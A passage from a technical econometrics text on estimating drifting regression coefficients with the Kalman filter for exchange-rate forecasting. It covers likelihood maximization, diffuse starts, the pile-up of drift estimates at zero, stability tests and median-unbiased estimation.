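$$\Omega = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -1 & 2 \\ -1 & 5.04 & -2.08 \\ 2 & -2.08 & 8.32 \end{pmatrix}$$

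The full covariance matrix has determinant 167.9, which equals the product of the three surprise variances, $5 \times 4.84 \times 6.937$. A computer can easily handle the full matrix for a few hundred months, so comparing the two values is a good test of newly written filter code.

### Finding the maximum

It helps to remove $\sigma^2$ from the search first. Under the restriction $Q = \lambda^2\sigma^2M^{-1}$ from the previous section, the drift covariance is proportional to $\sigma^2$. If the starting covariance is too, then $F_t = \sigma^2f_t$, where $f_t$ depends only on $\lambda$ and the predictors. The gain does not depend on $\sigma^2$ either. For any given $\lambda$, the best error variance is

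$$\hat\sigma^2(\lambda) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{e_t^2}{f_t}$$

Substituting this back leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone:

$$\ell(\lambda) = -\frac{T}{2}\left(\ln 2\pi + 1 + \ln\hat\sigma^2(\lambda)\right) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln f_t$$

Econometricians call this concentrating out $\sigma^2$. Estimating all the variances directly gives the same answer in principle, but Estima, which develops the econometrics package RATS, warns in *State Space Models* that the likelihood is often very flat when all the variances rise or fall together, which can make an optimizer stop short of the maximum. With $\sigma^2$ concentrated out, the starting variance must also be expressed relative to it, so the starting variance of 1 in the example would become $0.25\sigma^2$.

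Nothing in the formula prevents a drift variance from being negative, as long as every $F_t$ stays positive. An unrestricted search can therefore return a negative variance. The forecaster can then set it to zero and re-estimate the rest, but a change of parameters avoids the problem altogether:

- Searching over $\ln\lambda$ keeps the variance positive and copes well with very small values. It cannot return exactly zero, though. If the likelihood is highest at zero, the search heads towards minus infinity and stops at some arbitrary point. Estima mentions a log variance of about −30 as a typical sign of this.
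- Searching over $\lambda$ itself and squaring it allows an exact zero. The likelihood depends on $\lambda$ only through $\lambda^2$, so its slope at $\lambda = 0$ is always zero, and an optimizer that starts there will stay there even if the maximum lies elsewhere.

Estima recommends starting values within about an order of magnitude of the right variances, taken from a simpler model if necessary. The residual variance of a constant-coefficient regression is the obvious starting point for $\sigma^2$. *Stock Watson JASA 1998*, Estima's set of programs for reproducing results from Stock and Watson's article, starts the standard deviation of the drift at one hundredth of the error's, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.01$ for a standardized predictor. Measuring exchange-rate changes in percent instead of decimals also avoids tiny numbers in the optimization.

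Maximizing the likelihood takes more than one starting value, even for a very simple model. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015) simulated series of 100 observations in which a mean-reverting variable is measured with error. They estimated the two variances and the speed of reversion by maximum likelihood. In 30 percent of the simulations, the error in the estimates of the hidden variable was at least 50 percent larger than it was with the true parameters. In the bad cases they examined, the likelihood was flat in places and sometimes jagged or double-peaked.

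These problems were worst when measurement error was large relative to the movement of the hidden variable, as it is in exchange-rate regressions. They were less apparent when the hidden variable followed a random walk, which is another reason to prefer random-walk coefficients in a short sample.

With a single $\lambda$, the safest method is to evaluate $\ell(\lambda)$ on a grid instead of using an optimizer, say from 0 to 0.5 with closely spaced values near zero. If the model has several free drift variances, the forecaster can fix one of them at each grid value, maximize over the others from several starting points, and plot the maximized values. These curves, called profile likelihoods, are far more informative than a point estimate with a standard error.

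By the usual rule, the values of $\lambda$ whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum form an approximate 95 percent confidence interval. The rule assumes that the true value is not at the edge of the permitted range, so it is only a rough guide when the interval reaches zero. If the log-likelihood peaks well away from zero and is several units lower at $\lambda = 0$, the data are evidence of drift. If it is highest at zero and declines slowly, constant coefficients and moderate drift fit about equally well, so the estimate of zero is not strong evidence that the coefficients are constant.

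Proietti and Luati illustrate how flat such a curve can be. They simulated 100 observations of a random walk plus noise with $q = 0.01$ and deleted ten of them. The log-likelihood varied by about two units as $q$ ranged from about 0.00005 to 0.14. A researcher with a noisy sample of this size may therefore be unable to distinguish between two drift variances that differ by a factor of a thousand.

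### Where the filter starts

The filter needs a coefficient estimate and a variance before the first month. The natural starting point for a mean-reverting coefficient is its long-run distribution. For example, if $\rho = 0.95$ and the monthly shock has a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficient starts at $\bar\beta$ with a standard deviation of 0.32. A random-walk coefficient has no long-run distribution, so the forecaster has to choose the starting estimate and variance.

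A diffuse start gives the first coefficients infinite variance, meaning that the forecaster claims to know nothing about them. With one predictor, the first estimate is $y_1/x_1$, with variance $\sigma^2/x_1^2$. With $k$ coefficients, the first $k$ observations are usually enough to determine them. The surprises in those months have infinite variance, so we leave them out of the likelihood and replace $T$ with $T-k$ in the formulas above. Some programs approximate infinity with a number like ten million, which can cause rounding errors. Ansley and Kohn, in *Estimation, Filtering, and Smoothing in State Space Models*, derived an exact version that avoids this.

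In the three-month example, a diffuse start changes the coefficient estimates from 0.40, 0.33 and 0.83 to 2.00, 1.00 and 1.33. OLS without an intercept also gives 1.33, because the drift is too small to make a visible difference over three months.

If the coefficient is constant and $x_t^2 = 1$, a starting value with variance $P_0$ carries as much weight as $\sigma^2/P_0$ observations. With an error standard deviation of 3 percent and a starting variance of 1, the starting value counts as much as nine months of data, and after 100 months it still has a weight of $9/109$, or 8 percent. With a starting variance of 0.01, it counts as much as 900 months and still has a weight of 90 percent after 100 months. Drift in the coefficient reduces these weights, but if the starting variance is too small, the starting value can still dominate a sample of 100 observations.

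The filter can also start from coefficients estimated by OLS on a training sample. For given variances, this is the same as a diffuse start with the coefficients held constant during the training months. Byrne and colleagues prefer starting values based on data because they think a diffuse start leaves the coefficients more uncertain and may reduce forecasting power. They used such values in their main Bayesian estimates and when they experimented with maximum likelihood.

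The argument is strongest for forecasts made early in the sample. If 40 of 100 months go into training, only 60 remain for estimating the drift variance, which is hard to estimate precisely from few observations. The forecaster must also avoid running the filter over the training months again, because this would count them twice.

The last option is to treat the initial coefficients as unknown constants and estimate them together with the variances. For a given $\lambda$, generalized least squares estimates them directly, so the optimizer need not search over them. Searching over every unknown quickly becomes impractical as predictors are added. According to Estima, a regression with ten predictors would have well over 100 free parameters if the search included the initial coefficients, their covariance matrix and a full drift covariance matrix.

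Treating the first coefficients as constants biases the drift variance towards zero. Francke, Koopman and de Vos (2008), in *Likelihood Functions for State Space Models with Diffuse Initial Conditions*, show where the bias comes from. With $\sigma^2$ and $\lambda$ given, the two log-likelihoods differ, apart from constants, by the term

$$-\frac{1}{2}\ln\left|X'\Omega^{-1}X\right|$$

which only the diffuse version includes. Here $X$ contains the predictors for all months, and $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the data, divided by $\sigma^2$, for fixed first coefficients. The matrix $X'\Omega^{-1}X$ measures how much the sample reveals about those coefficients. When coefficients drift quickly, later months reveal little about where they began, so the determinant is smaller and the extra term is larger. Leaving it out therefore puts fast drift at a disadvantage. (Francke and colleagues call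 the version without the term the profile likelihood, although it is a different thing from the curve over $\lambda$ described above.)

In a sample of 100, the treatment of the first coefficient makes a substantial difference to the estimated drift. In simulations by Stock and Watson, rescaled to that length, only the intercept drifted and the true $\lambda$ was 0.05. The drift estimate was exactly zero in 65 percent of samples when they treated the first coefficient as an unknown constant, and in 35 percent when they used a diffuse start. On 195 quarters of US output growth, treating the first coefficient as an unknown constant gave a drift standard deviation of zero, which implies constant trend growth of 1.8 percent a year. The diffuse start gave a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, with trend growth slowing from 1.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.7 percent in the early 1990s.

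A diffuse start is the best default for maximum likelihood. Proietti and Luati favour it for short samples in which the hidden movement is small compared with the noise, which describes monthly exchange rates well. Francke and colleagues warn that the standard diffuse likelihood can be misleading if the transition matrix $G$ contains parameters to be estimated, and they recommend a corrected version called the marginal likelihood. With random-walk coefficients, the two likelihoods give the same estimates.

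### The long-run gain

After enough months, the effect of the start wears off and the gain settles down. Its long-run value shows what a given drift variance means for the forecasts. Take one coefficient, with $x_t^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, so that the drift variance equals the signal-to-noise ratio $q$. Let $P$ be the variance of the coefficient before each update. The update reduces it to

$$P - \frac{P^2}{1+P} = \frac{P}{1+P}$$

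and the next month's drift adds $q$. In the steady state, these two changes cancel:

$$P = \frac{P}{1+P} + q \quad\Rightarrow\quad P^2 - qP - q = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}$$

The gain is $K = P/(1+P)$, which equals $P - q$ by the first equation. When $q$ is small, $\sqrt{q^2 + 4q}$ is close to $2\sqrt q$, so both $P$ and $K$ are close to $\sqrt q = \lambda$. If $x_t = -1$, the gain has the same size but a negative sign. For other values of $\sigma^2$, $P$ scales in proportion to $\sigma^2$ and the gain stays the same.

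Each update also multiplies the weight on older data by $1-K$. The last column of the table shows how long an observation's weight takes to halve.

| λ | q | P | K | Months until the weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.00000625 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 277 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 69 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0202 | 0.0198 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.640 | 0.390 | 1.4 |

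At $\lambda = 0.02$, the largest value in Rossi's grid, the estimated coefficient changes by only about 0.1 if a currency rises 5 percentage points more than forecast. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the same forecast error would change it by almost 2, and the estimate would depend mostly on the last few months.

The gain can take a long time to reach its steady state. With a diffuse start and constant coefficients, the gain in month $t$ is $1/t$, as in recursive OLS. For $\lambda = 0.01$, the gain after 100 months is about 0.013, compared with 0.010 for recursive OLS. The two methods will give similar forecasts at that point, so a test on a short sample may find little difference between them. In the three-month example, where $q = 0.01$, the long-run gain would be 0.095. The first two gains were about twice as large in absolute value because the forecaster was still very uncertain about the starting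 coefficient.

Real predictors do not have $x_t^2 = 1$ every month, even after standardization, so the gain fluctuates around its long-run level. Months with unusual predictor values affect the coefficients most. For instance, if the interest differential is three standard deviations from its mean, that month's gain is nearly three times its normal size.

### Filtered and smoothed estimates

The estimates $b_{t|t}$ are filtered, meaning that they use only data up to month $t$. Smoothed estimates $b_{t|T}$ use the whole sample, including everything that happened later. With random-walk coefficients, the smoother starts from the last filtered estimate and works backwards:

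$$b_{t|T} = b_{t|t} + P_{t|t}P_{t+1|t}^{-1}\left(b_{t+1|T} - b_{t+1|t}\right)$$

If later data suggest that next month's coefficient was higher than predicted, this month's was probably higher too. In the three-month example, the two sets of estimates look very different:

| Month | Filtered | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The filtered estimate of the coefficient more than doubles in month 3, while the smoothed estimates barely change, which is reasonable given a drift standard deviation of 0.2 a month. The filtered estimate jumps mostly because the third observation showed that the coefficient had probably been higher all along. Filtered paths often move sharply early in a sample for this reason, so they are poor evidence that a relationship has changed.

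Smoothing is equivalent to one large regression. Sant (1977), in *Generalized Least Squares Applied to Time Varying Parameter Models*, showed that both the filter and the smoother are forms of generalized least squares. Suppose there is one coefficient with drift variance $\sigma_\beta^2$. With a diffuse start, the smoothed path minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(y_t - x_t\beta_t)^2}{\sigma^2} + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{(\beta_t - \beta_{t-1})^2}{\sigma_\beta^2}$$

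The first sum rewards a path that fits the data, and the second penalizes movement. A smaller drift variance raises the penalty and flattens the path.

Smoothed estimates are best for describing history, such as whether the coefficient on inflation changed when a central bank adopted an inflation target. Forecasts for past dates must use filtered estimates, because the smoothed coefficient for 2008 depends on data from 2009 and later. The two coincide at the end of the sample, so a forecaster who only wants next month's forecast can use either. Filtered estimates also depend on later data if the variances are estimated from the full sample, so a forecasting test must re-estimate the variances at each date using only the data available then.

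### Treating estimated variances as known

After maximizing the likelihood, the forecaster normally runs the filter as though the estimated variances were the true ones. Byrne and colleagues object that errors can accumulate, because any error in the estimated variances carries over to the coefficients. They prefer Bayesian methods, which treat the coefficients and variances as jointly uncertain.

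The objection is correct, but the problem is small in large samples. In *Bootstrap prediction mean squared errors of unobserved states*, Rodríguez and Ruiz split the expected squared error of a coefficient estimate into two parts. The filter's $P$ includes the error that would remain if the variances were known, but not the error that comes from estimating them. In their simulations of a random walk plus noise with $q = 0.25$, the filter understated the expected squared error on average by 13.6 percent with 40 observations, 6.5 percent with 100 and 1 percent with 500.

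An error of 6.5 percent in a variance is only about 3 percent in a standard deviation, but $q = 0.25$ corresponds to $\lambda = 0.5$, and drift that fast is comparatively easy to estimate. The understatement could be much larger for realistic exchange-rate values, particularly if the estimated drift variance is zero, because the filter then treats the coefficients as constant.

Understating the coefficient variance has little effect on forecast intervals for a currency, because the regression error accounts for most of their width. With one standardized predictor, $\sigma = 3$ percent and $\lambda = 0.01$, the long-run coefficient variance is about 0.09. If the true variance were twice as large, the forecast interval would be only 0.5 percent too narrow.

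The point forecast is a greater concern, because a poor estimate of $\lambda$ gives the wrong gain, and correcting the standard errors does not fix that. The simplest check is to compute the forecast at several values of $\lambda$ that the profile likelihood does not rule out. If the forecasts agree, the objection hardly matters in that application. If they differ, the forecaster can average them with weights proportional to the likelihood, which is close to a Bayesian estimate that gives all grid values equal prior probability.

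Researchers who need reliable uncertainty bands for the coefficients can use a bootstrap. *Decomposing the spectral density function of an ARMA process* (2026) sets out the procedure for a different state-space model, but it applies directly here. Researchers divide each surprise by its standard deviation, resample the results with replacement, and feed the draws through the estimated model to create an artificial exchange-rate series. Maximum likelihood on that series gives a new set of variances. Repeating this many times shows how much the variance estimates would differ across samples.

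Rodríguez and Ruiz then run the filter on the original data with each of the $B$ sets of variances. For one coefficient, the corrected variance is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}P^{(j)} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left(b^{(j)} - \bar b\right)^2$$

where $b^{(j)}$ and $P^{(j)}$ come from run $j$ and $\bar b$ is the average estimate. With 100 observations, this reduced the understatement from 6.5 to 1.3 percent. An older method, which draws the variances from a normal distribution around their estimates, reduced it to 3.1 percent. The bootstrap is less useful when the estimated drift variance is zero. Every artificial series then has constant coefficients, so the procedure cannot reveal how much drift the original estimate may have missed.

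### Software

Several maintained packages include the filter, the likelihood and the smoother. RATS offers a diffuse start and can concentrate out the error variance, but only on request, because it treats the variances as known by default. Doan's (2026) *STOCKWATSONJASA1998* provides RATS code that reproduces Stock and Watson's estimates and is a convenient template for a TVP model. Stata lets the user choose between one-step, filtered and smoothed estimates of the coefficients. According to SAS's *The SSM Procedure*, estimates from the diffuse likelihood have a smaller bias than those from the version with fixed first coefficients. In R, the dlm package combines the Kalman filter with numerical optimization. Auger-Méthé and colleagues used it to check their results and found similar estimation problems, so switching software will not solve the problem of a sample that contains too little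 information.

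## When maximum likelihood reports no coefficient movement

In short samples, maximum likelihood often estimates the drift variance as exactly zero even though the coefficients have moved. Econometricians call this the pile-up problem because a large share of the estimates in simulations pile up at zero. A forecaster who accepts the zero estimate is in effect using recursive OLS.

### Why the likelihood can peak at zero

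The simplest case is the local-level model, a regression with nothing but a drifting intercept:

$$y_t = \beta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_{t-1} + v_t$$

Drift shows up as slow movement in $y_t$, but pure noise contains some slow movement too. To compare the two, split the data into waves. The first wave completes half a cycle over the sample, the second a full cycle, and so on. Let $w_k$ be the size of wave $k$, scaled so that $w_k^2$ averages one if the intercept is constant. Shephard (1993), in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1) and a Local Level Model*, derived the slope of the log-likelihood with a diffuse start. At $q = 0$ in a large sample, it is approximately

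$$\frac{T^2}{2}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{w_k^2}{k^2\pi^2} - \frac{1}{6}\right)$$

The weights $1/(k^2\pi^2)$ add up to 1/6, so the slope averages zero when the intercept is constant. But the slowest wave has 61 percent of the total weight, and the square of a normal variable is below its mean about two thirds of the time, so the slope is negative in 66 percent of samples. In those samples, the likelihood falls as soon as $q$ becomes positive, and the estimate is zero unless there is a higher peak further out, which is rare. In Shephard's simulations with 50 or more observations, only about 1 percent of samples had more than one peak.

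If the intercept drifts, the average of $w_k^2$ rises to $1 + (\lambda T)^2/(k^2\pi^2)$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and 300 months, the average is 1.9 for the slowest wave and 1.2 for the next. Each sample contains only one draw of each wave, so noise can easily hide a difference of this size.

Shephard and Harvey (1990), in *On the probability of estimating a deterministic component in the local level model*, showed that the chance of a zero estimate depends heavily on how the filter starts. If the forecaster treats the first coefficient as an unknown constant, the likelihood lacks the determinant term discussed in the previous section, and the 1/6 in the formula becomes 1/2. With a constant intercept, the weighted sum exceeds 1/2 in only about 4 percent of samples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Regression Models with Stochastic Trend Components* (1993) extends the finding to regressions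 with a drifting trend.

### How often it happens

The chance of a zero estimate depends on $\lambda$ and the sample size mainly through their product, $\lambda T$. The table gives the probabilities that Stock and Watson simulated for the local-level model, with $\lambda T$ converted into values of $\lambda$ for two sample lengths.

| λT | λ with 100 months | λ with 300 months | Zero estimates, first coefficient an unknown constant | Zero estimates, diffuse start |
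|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% | 66% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 91% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 81% | 47% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 56% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 30% | 13% |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.047 | 15% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.067 | 7% | 2% |

Even when $\lambda = 0.02$, which is fast drift for a currency, maximum likelihood with a diffuse start estimates $\lambda$ as zero in 28 percent of 300-month samples. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the forecaster would need about 1,500 months, or 125 years, of data to reduce the chance of a zero estimate to 5 percent.

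These simulations used 500 observations, but the results seem to hold in much smaller samples. Shephard describes an experiment by Ansley and Newbold with 50 observations and a moving-average model, the form the local-level model takes after differencing. Their setting corresponds to $\lambda T = 5.3$, for which the table implies an estimate of zero in about a third of samples. Of their 10,000 estimates, 3,278 were at or very near the value that implies no drift. Cryer and Ledolter later proved that estimates can be exactly at that value, which Ansley and Newbold had believed impossible.

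In a regression, the probability also depends on the predictor. With a single stationary predictor of unit variance, the figures should be close to those in the table for large samples. They may be quite different for a very persistent predictor such as an interest differential.

An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the coefficients are constant. Suppose a forecaster with 300 months of data and a diffuse start initially considers $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ equally likely. Maximum likelihood gives an estimate of zero 66 percent of the time when $\lambda = 0$ and 47 percent of the time when $\lambda = 0.01$, so a zero estimate raises the probability of constant coefficients only from 50 to 58 percent.

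Estimates above zero also tend to be too low. At $\lambda T = 5$, 64 percent of the diffuse estimates were below the true value. When the first coefficient was treated as an unknown constant, 77 percent were too low and the median estimate was zero.

### Testing for drift at the boundary

The usual t and likelihood-ratio tests are not valid for checking whether the drift variance is zero. Both assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true value, but a variance cannot be negative, so if the true value is zero, the estimate can only err upwards.

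The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the maximized log-likelihood and its value at zero drift. If the coefficients are constant, the statistic is exactly zero in 66 percent of samples with a diffuse start, so the usual 5 percent critical value, 3.84, is too high and the test rejects too rarely. A standard correction for variances at the boundary lowers the critical value to 2.71, but it assumes that the statistic is zero half the time. The t test is no better, because the t statistic is zero whenever the estimate is zero, however uncertain the estimate is. Stock and Watson left out the standard error of the drift for this reason.

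The problem can remain even when the true drift variance is positive. Shephard found that the normal approximation needs quite a large sample to be useful even at $q = 0.1$ ($\lambda = 0.32$), which is far faster drift than anyone expects in a currency.

Stability tests avoid the boundary by estimating only the constant-coefficient regression and looking for signs of drift in its residuals $\hat u_t$. Nyblom's (1989) statistic uses running sums:

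$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t'V^{-1}S_t, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s\hat u_s, \qquad V = \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_tx_t'$$

OLS makes the running sum end at zero. If a slope is above its average early in the sample and below it later, the sum rises and then falls, which makes $L$ large. The 5 percent critical value for one coefficient is about 0.46.

In the local-level model, $L$ is also approximately the weighted sum of squared waves in Shephard's formula. The likelihood therefore slopes upwards at zero if $L$ exceeds 1/6 with a diffuse start, or 1/2 with the first coefficient treated as an unknown constant. The second threshold is slightly higher than the test's 5 percent critical value, so a forecaster who uses it will usually find drift only when the evidence is about strong enough to reject stability at that level.

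The Quandt likelihood ratio (QLR), also known as the sup-Wald test, looks for a single break. For each possible break date $\tau$, the forecaster fits separate regressions before and after it and compares their sums of squared residuals (SSR) with that of the full sample:

$$F(\tau) = \frac{SSR_{\text{full}} - SSR_{\text{before}} - SSR_{\text{after}}}{k\,(SSR_{\text{before}} + SSR_{\text{after}})/(T-k)}$$

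The QLR statistic is the largest $F(\tau)$ over the middle 70 percent of the sample. It needs its own critical values, because the largest of many F statistics tends to be high even if nothing has changed. When the test is for a change in one coefficient and that coefficient is constant, the statistic's median is 3.2.

Although the QLR test assumes a single break, Stock and Watson found that it also detects gradual drift. It has about the same power as Nyblom's test when drift is slow and more power when drift is fast. Neither test has much power in the range that matters for exchange rates. At the 5 percent level, they detect drift about 25 percent of the time when $\lambda T = 4$ and 50 percent of the time when $\lambda T = 7$. With 300 months of data, they would miss even $\lambda = 0.02$ more than half the time.

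### The median-unbiased estimator

Stock and Watson turned these tests into an estimator. A stability statistic tends to be larger when drift is faster, so they simulated its median for each value of $\lambda T$ and took as their estimate the value whose median matches the statistic in the data. In large samples, this estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, unless the true drift is so close to zero that more than half of the estimates are zero or the lowest values available.

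The procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the regression with constant coefficients, using GLS if the errors are serially correlated.
2. Compute $L$ or QLR.
3. Find the matching $\lambda T$ in the lookup table, interpolating between rows. If the statistic is below the first row, the estimate is zero.
4. Divide by $T$ to get $\lambda$. With one standardized predictor, multiply by the standard deviation of the regression error to get the standard deviation of the drift, then square it for the drift variance. For serially correlated errors, use their long-run standard deviation, which also reflects the correlation.
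5. Hold that drift fixed, estimate the other parameters by maximum likelihood and run the Kalman filter.

Part of Stock and Watson's table for one coefficient is:

| λT | Median of L | Median of QLR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.118 | 3.20 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 3.42 |
| 3 | 0.169 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 4.85 |
| 5 | 0.266 | 5.69 |
| 7 | 0.387 | 7.63 |
| 10 | 0.670 | 11.84 |
| 15 | 1.360 | 21.68 |
| 20 | 2.127 | 33.31 |

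Suppose the QLR statistic is 5.0 in a sample of 300 months with an error standard deviation of 3 percent. Interpolation gives $\lambda T = 4.18$, so $\lambda$ is 0.014. The coefficient's monthly drift then has a standard deviation of 0.042 and a variance of 0.0017.

The same approach gives a confidence interval, which contains every $\lambda T$ for which the observed statistic would be neither unusually high nor unusually low. Models with several drifting coefficients need a different table, which the forecaster can make by simulating data with the actual predictors at each value of $\lambda$. These simulations also account for very persistent predictors.

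Median-unbiased estimates can also be zero, but less often. At $\lambda T = 3$, the QLR version gives a zero in 35 percent of samples, compared with 47 percent for maximum likelihood with a diffuse start. However, the QLR version is less precise when drift is faster. For the same chance of coming within 50 percent of the true value, maximum likelihood needs only 74 percent as many observations as the QLR version at $\lambda T = 10$, and 40 percent as many at $\lambda T = 20$. *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams' estimates of the natural rate of interest* (Buncic, 2020) therefore recommends maximum likelihood with a diffuse start unless the drift is very slow.

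Buncic also shows how the method can go wrong. Holston, Laubach and Williams (2017) used it in a widely cited model of the natural rate of interest, but they computed the stability statistics from an intermediate regression that did not match their final model and had, for instance, an extra intercept. When Buncic corrected the mismatch, the estimate of one drift ratio fell from 0.030 to 0.0008. In simulated data without this drift, the original procedure still gave an average estimate of up to 0.029. A forecaster should therefore compute the stability statistic from the same regression that the TVP model will use.

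Maximum likelihood is also worth trying again as data accumulate. *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* (2021) finds no pile-up at zero for the drift in trend growth in current US data, though it says there may have been one in the data available up to 2002.

### US trend growth

Stock and Watson applied both approaches to growth in US output per person from 1947 to 1995. Their maximum likelihood estimates showed no drift with an unknown constant start and a little drift with a diffuse start. The slope formula predicts this pattern when Nyblom's statistic is between 1/6 and 1/2, and here it was 0.21.

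No test rejected constant trend growth at the 10 percent level, but the median-unbiased estimate based on $L$ was $\lambda T = 4.1$. Dividing by 195 quarters gives $\lambda = 0.021$. Multiplying this by the long-run standard deviation of the error, about 6.0, gives a drift standard deviation of 0.13, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.62. The table shows average trend growth at each drift setting.

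| Drift standard deviation | Source | 1947–1970 | 1970–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ML, unknown constant start | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 0.04 | ML, diffuse start | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| 0.13 | Median-unbiased, from L | 2.16 | 1.47 |
| 0.62 | Upper confidence limit, from L | 2.43 | 1.23 |

*Percent a year, from Stock and Watson. Actual growth averaged 2.46 and 1.22 percent.*

The estimate of 0.13 implies a substantial slowdown, but it depends heavily on the choice of test. The QLR statistic of 3.31 gives a drift standard deviation of only 0.03, and another test gives zero. Buncic replicated the study and found a small error in the original code. Correcting it raised the estimate from 0.13 to 0.15, but the confidence interval still included zero. Median-unbiased estimation removes much of the bias towards zero, but its estimates are still imprecise when the sample is short.

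### Does a regression-based estimator solve the problem?

Ito, Noda and Wada (2022), in *An Alternative Estimation Method for Time-Varying Parameter Models*, propose estimating the whole coefficient path with one large regression, without a Kalman filter. They claim that this makes the risk of pile-up negligible.

The regression stacks two sets of equations. In one, each outcome equals the predictors times that period's coefficients plus an error, and in the other, each coefficient equals its previous value plus a shock. The forecaster first runs OLS, which weights every equation equally, and uses the residuals to estimate the variances of the errors and the shocks. These variances determine the weights for a GLS regression, and the forecaster can then repeat the reweighting.

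With the correct variances, the GLS step reproduces the Kalman filter's smoothed estimates, as Sant had shown. The problem is that the first step uses equal weights, which amounts to assuming that the drift variance equals the error variance, so that $\lambda = 1$ for a predictor of unit variance. The long-run gain is then 0.62, which makes the coefficients follow almost every movement in the data.

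For example, suppose the intercept in a local-level model is constant and $y_t$ is pure noise. In a long sample, the OLS residuals nevertheless imply $\lambda = 0.69$, and the residuals from the first GLS regression imply 0.36. The method avoids zeros here by estimating drift that does not exist. With further rounds, the estimate would keep falling to almost zero even if the intercept did drift slowly, because the smoothed path moves less than the true coefficient and the residuals do not correct for this.

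Simulations by Ito and colleagues support the same conclusion. The simulated data came from a three-variable vector autoregression with 21 drifting coefficients, in which each variable depends on past values of all three. The table uses results from the 2017 version, *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, and shows the standard deviation of the estimated coefficients over time divided by that of the true ones, so the ideal value is 1. The drift standard deviation was 0.03 throughout.

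| Error standard deviation | Observations | OLS | First GLS | Second GLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1.60 | 1.07 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.22 | 3.31 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 1.44 |
| 0.02 | 250 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 250 | 1.30 | 1.02 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 250 | 2.09 | 2.09 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 250 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0.87 |

(The predictors are past values of the same variables and become more variable along with the errors, so these settings do not translate directly into values of $\lambda$.)

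When the errors are large, OLS and the first GLS regression exaggerate coefficient movement three- to fourfold with 100 observations, and still more than twofold with 250. The second GLS regression appears much more accurate in the noisy 100-observation cases, but it finds only about a third of the true movement when the error standard deviation is 0.2, so its apparent accuracy may be luck. In the 2022 version, repeating the GLS step exaggerates movement much as the first round does. For small samples, its authors recommend a variant that computes the variances from fitted values instead of residuals.

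An estimated path can move by the right amount and still be inaccurate. With 100 observations and an error standard deviation of 1, the OLS path missed the true coefficient by 0.27 on average and the second GLS path by 0.14. The true coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.11 over the sample, so a flat line at each coefficient's true average would have been closer than either path.

The simulations also leave the main question open, because they include no case with constant coefficients and the tables do not show how often the estimated drift variance is close to zero. In the 2022 version, the authors discard the GLS results whenever the estimated variances degenerate, which could remove some of the collapses to zero that the study is meant to count. They attribute the absence of pile-up partly to imprecise variance estimates. Their claim is correct only in that the procedure seldom returns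 a zero, which is no reason to trust the drift it reports.

### What to do with an estimate of zero

A zero estimate of $\lambda$ may be a result of the settings, so the forecaster should first check that the filter has a diffuse start and that the optimizer did not begin at $\lambda = 0$. The forecaster should then inspect the profile likelihood between 0 and about 0.05. A second peak, or a fall of only half a unit between 0 and 0.02, is a reason to doubt the estimate.

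The 1.92 rule for confidence intervals is unreliable at the boundary, but the forecaster can use a simulation instead. The forecaster generates a thousand artificial exchange-rate series with the actual predictors and $\lambda = 0.01$, estimates the model on each, and counts how many estimates of $\lambda$ are zero. If 450 are zero, then a zero estimate from the real data is only weak evidence against drift of that speed.

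The next step is a stability test, ideally QLR, along with the median-unbiased estimate and its upper confidence limit. If the test rejects stability even though the maximum likelihood estimate is zero, the reason may be changing volatility or a single abrupt break, which random-walk drift describes poorly. If the test does not reject, the upper limit is more useful than the p-value because it shows how much drift is still consistent with the data.

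The forecaster should also compare forecasts across the grid, as in the previous section, using small values of $\lambda$ such as 0, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. With 300 months of data, an error standard deviation of 3 percent and $\lambda = 0.01$, a coefficient's current value typically differs from its sample average by $\lambda\sigma\sqrt{T/3}$, or 0.3. For a predictor one standard deviation from its mean, that changes the monthly forecast by 0.3 percentage points. If the forecasts in the actual data differ by much less, the forecaster can safely keep the estimate of zero. Otherwise, either the median-unbiased value or the likelihood-weighted average is a better choice than zero or than the largest $\lambda$, which could make the coefficients follow noise.

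## When the estimated coefficients follow noise, and how to restrain them

In a short sample, maximum likelihood can also greatly overestimate the drift variance, and the coefficients then follow shocks unrelated to the predictors. The fitted path adds noise to every forecast, even though it looks informative.

### How large the estimates can get

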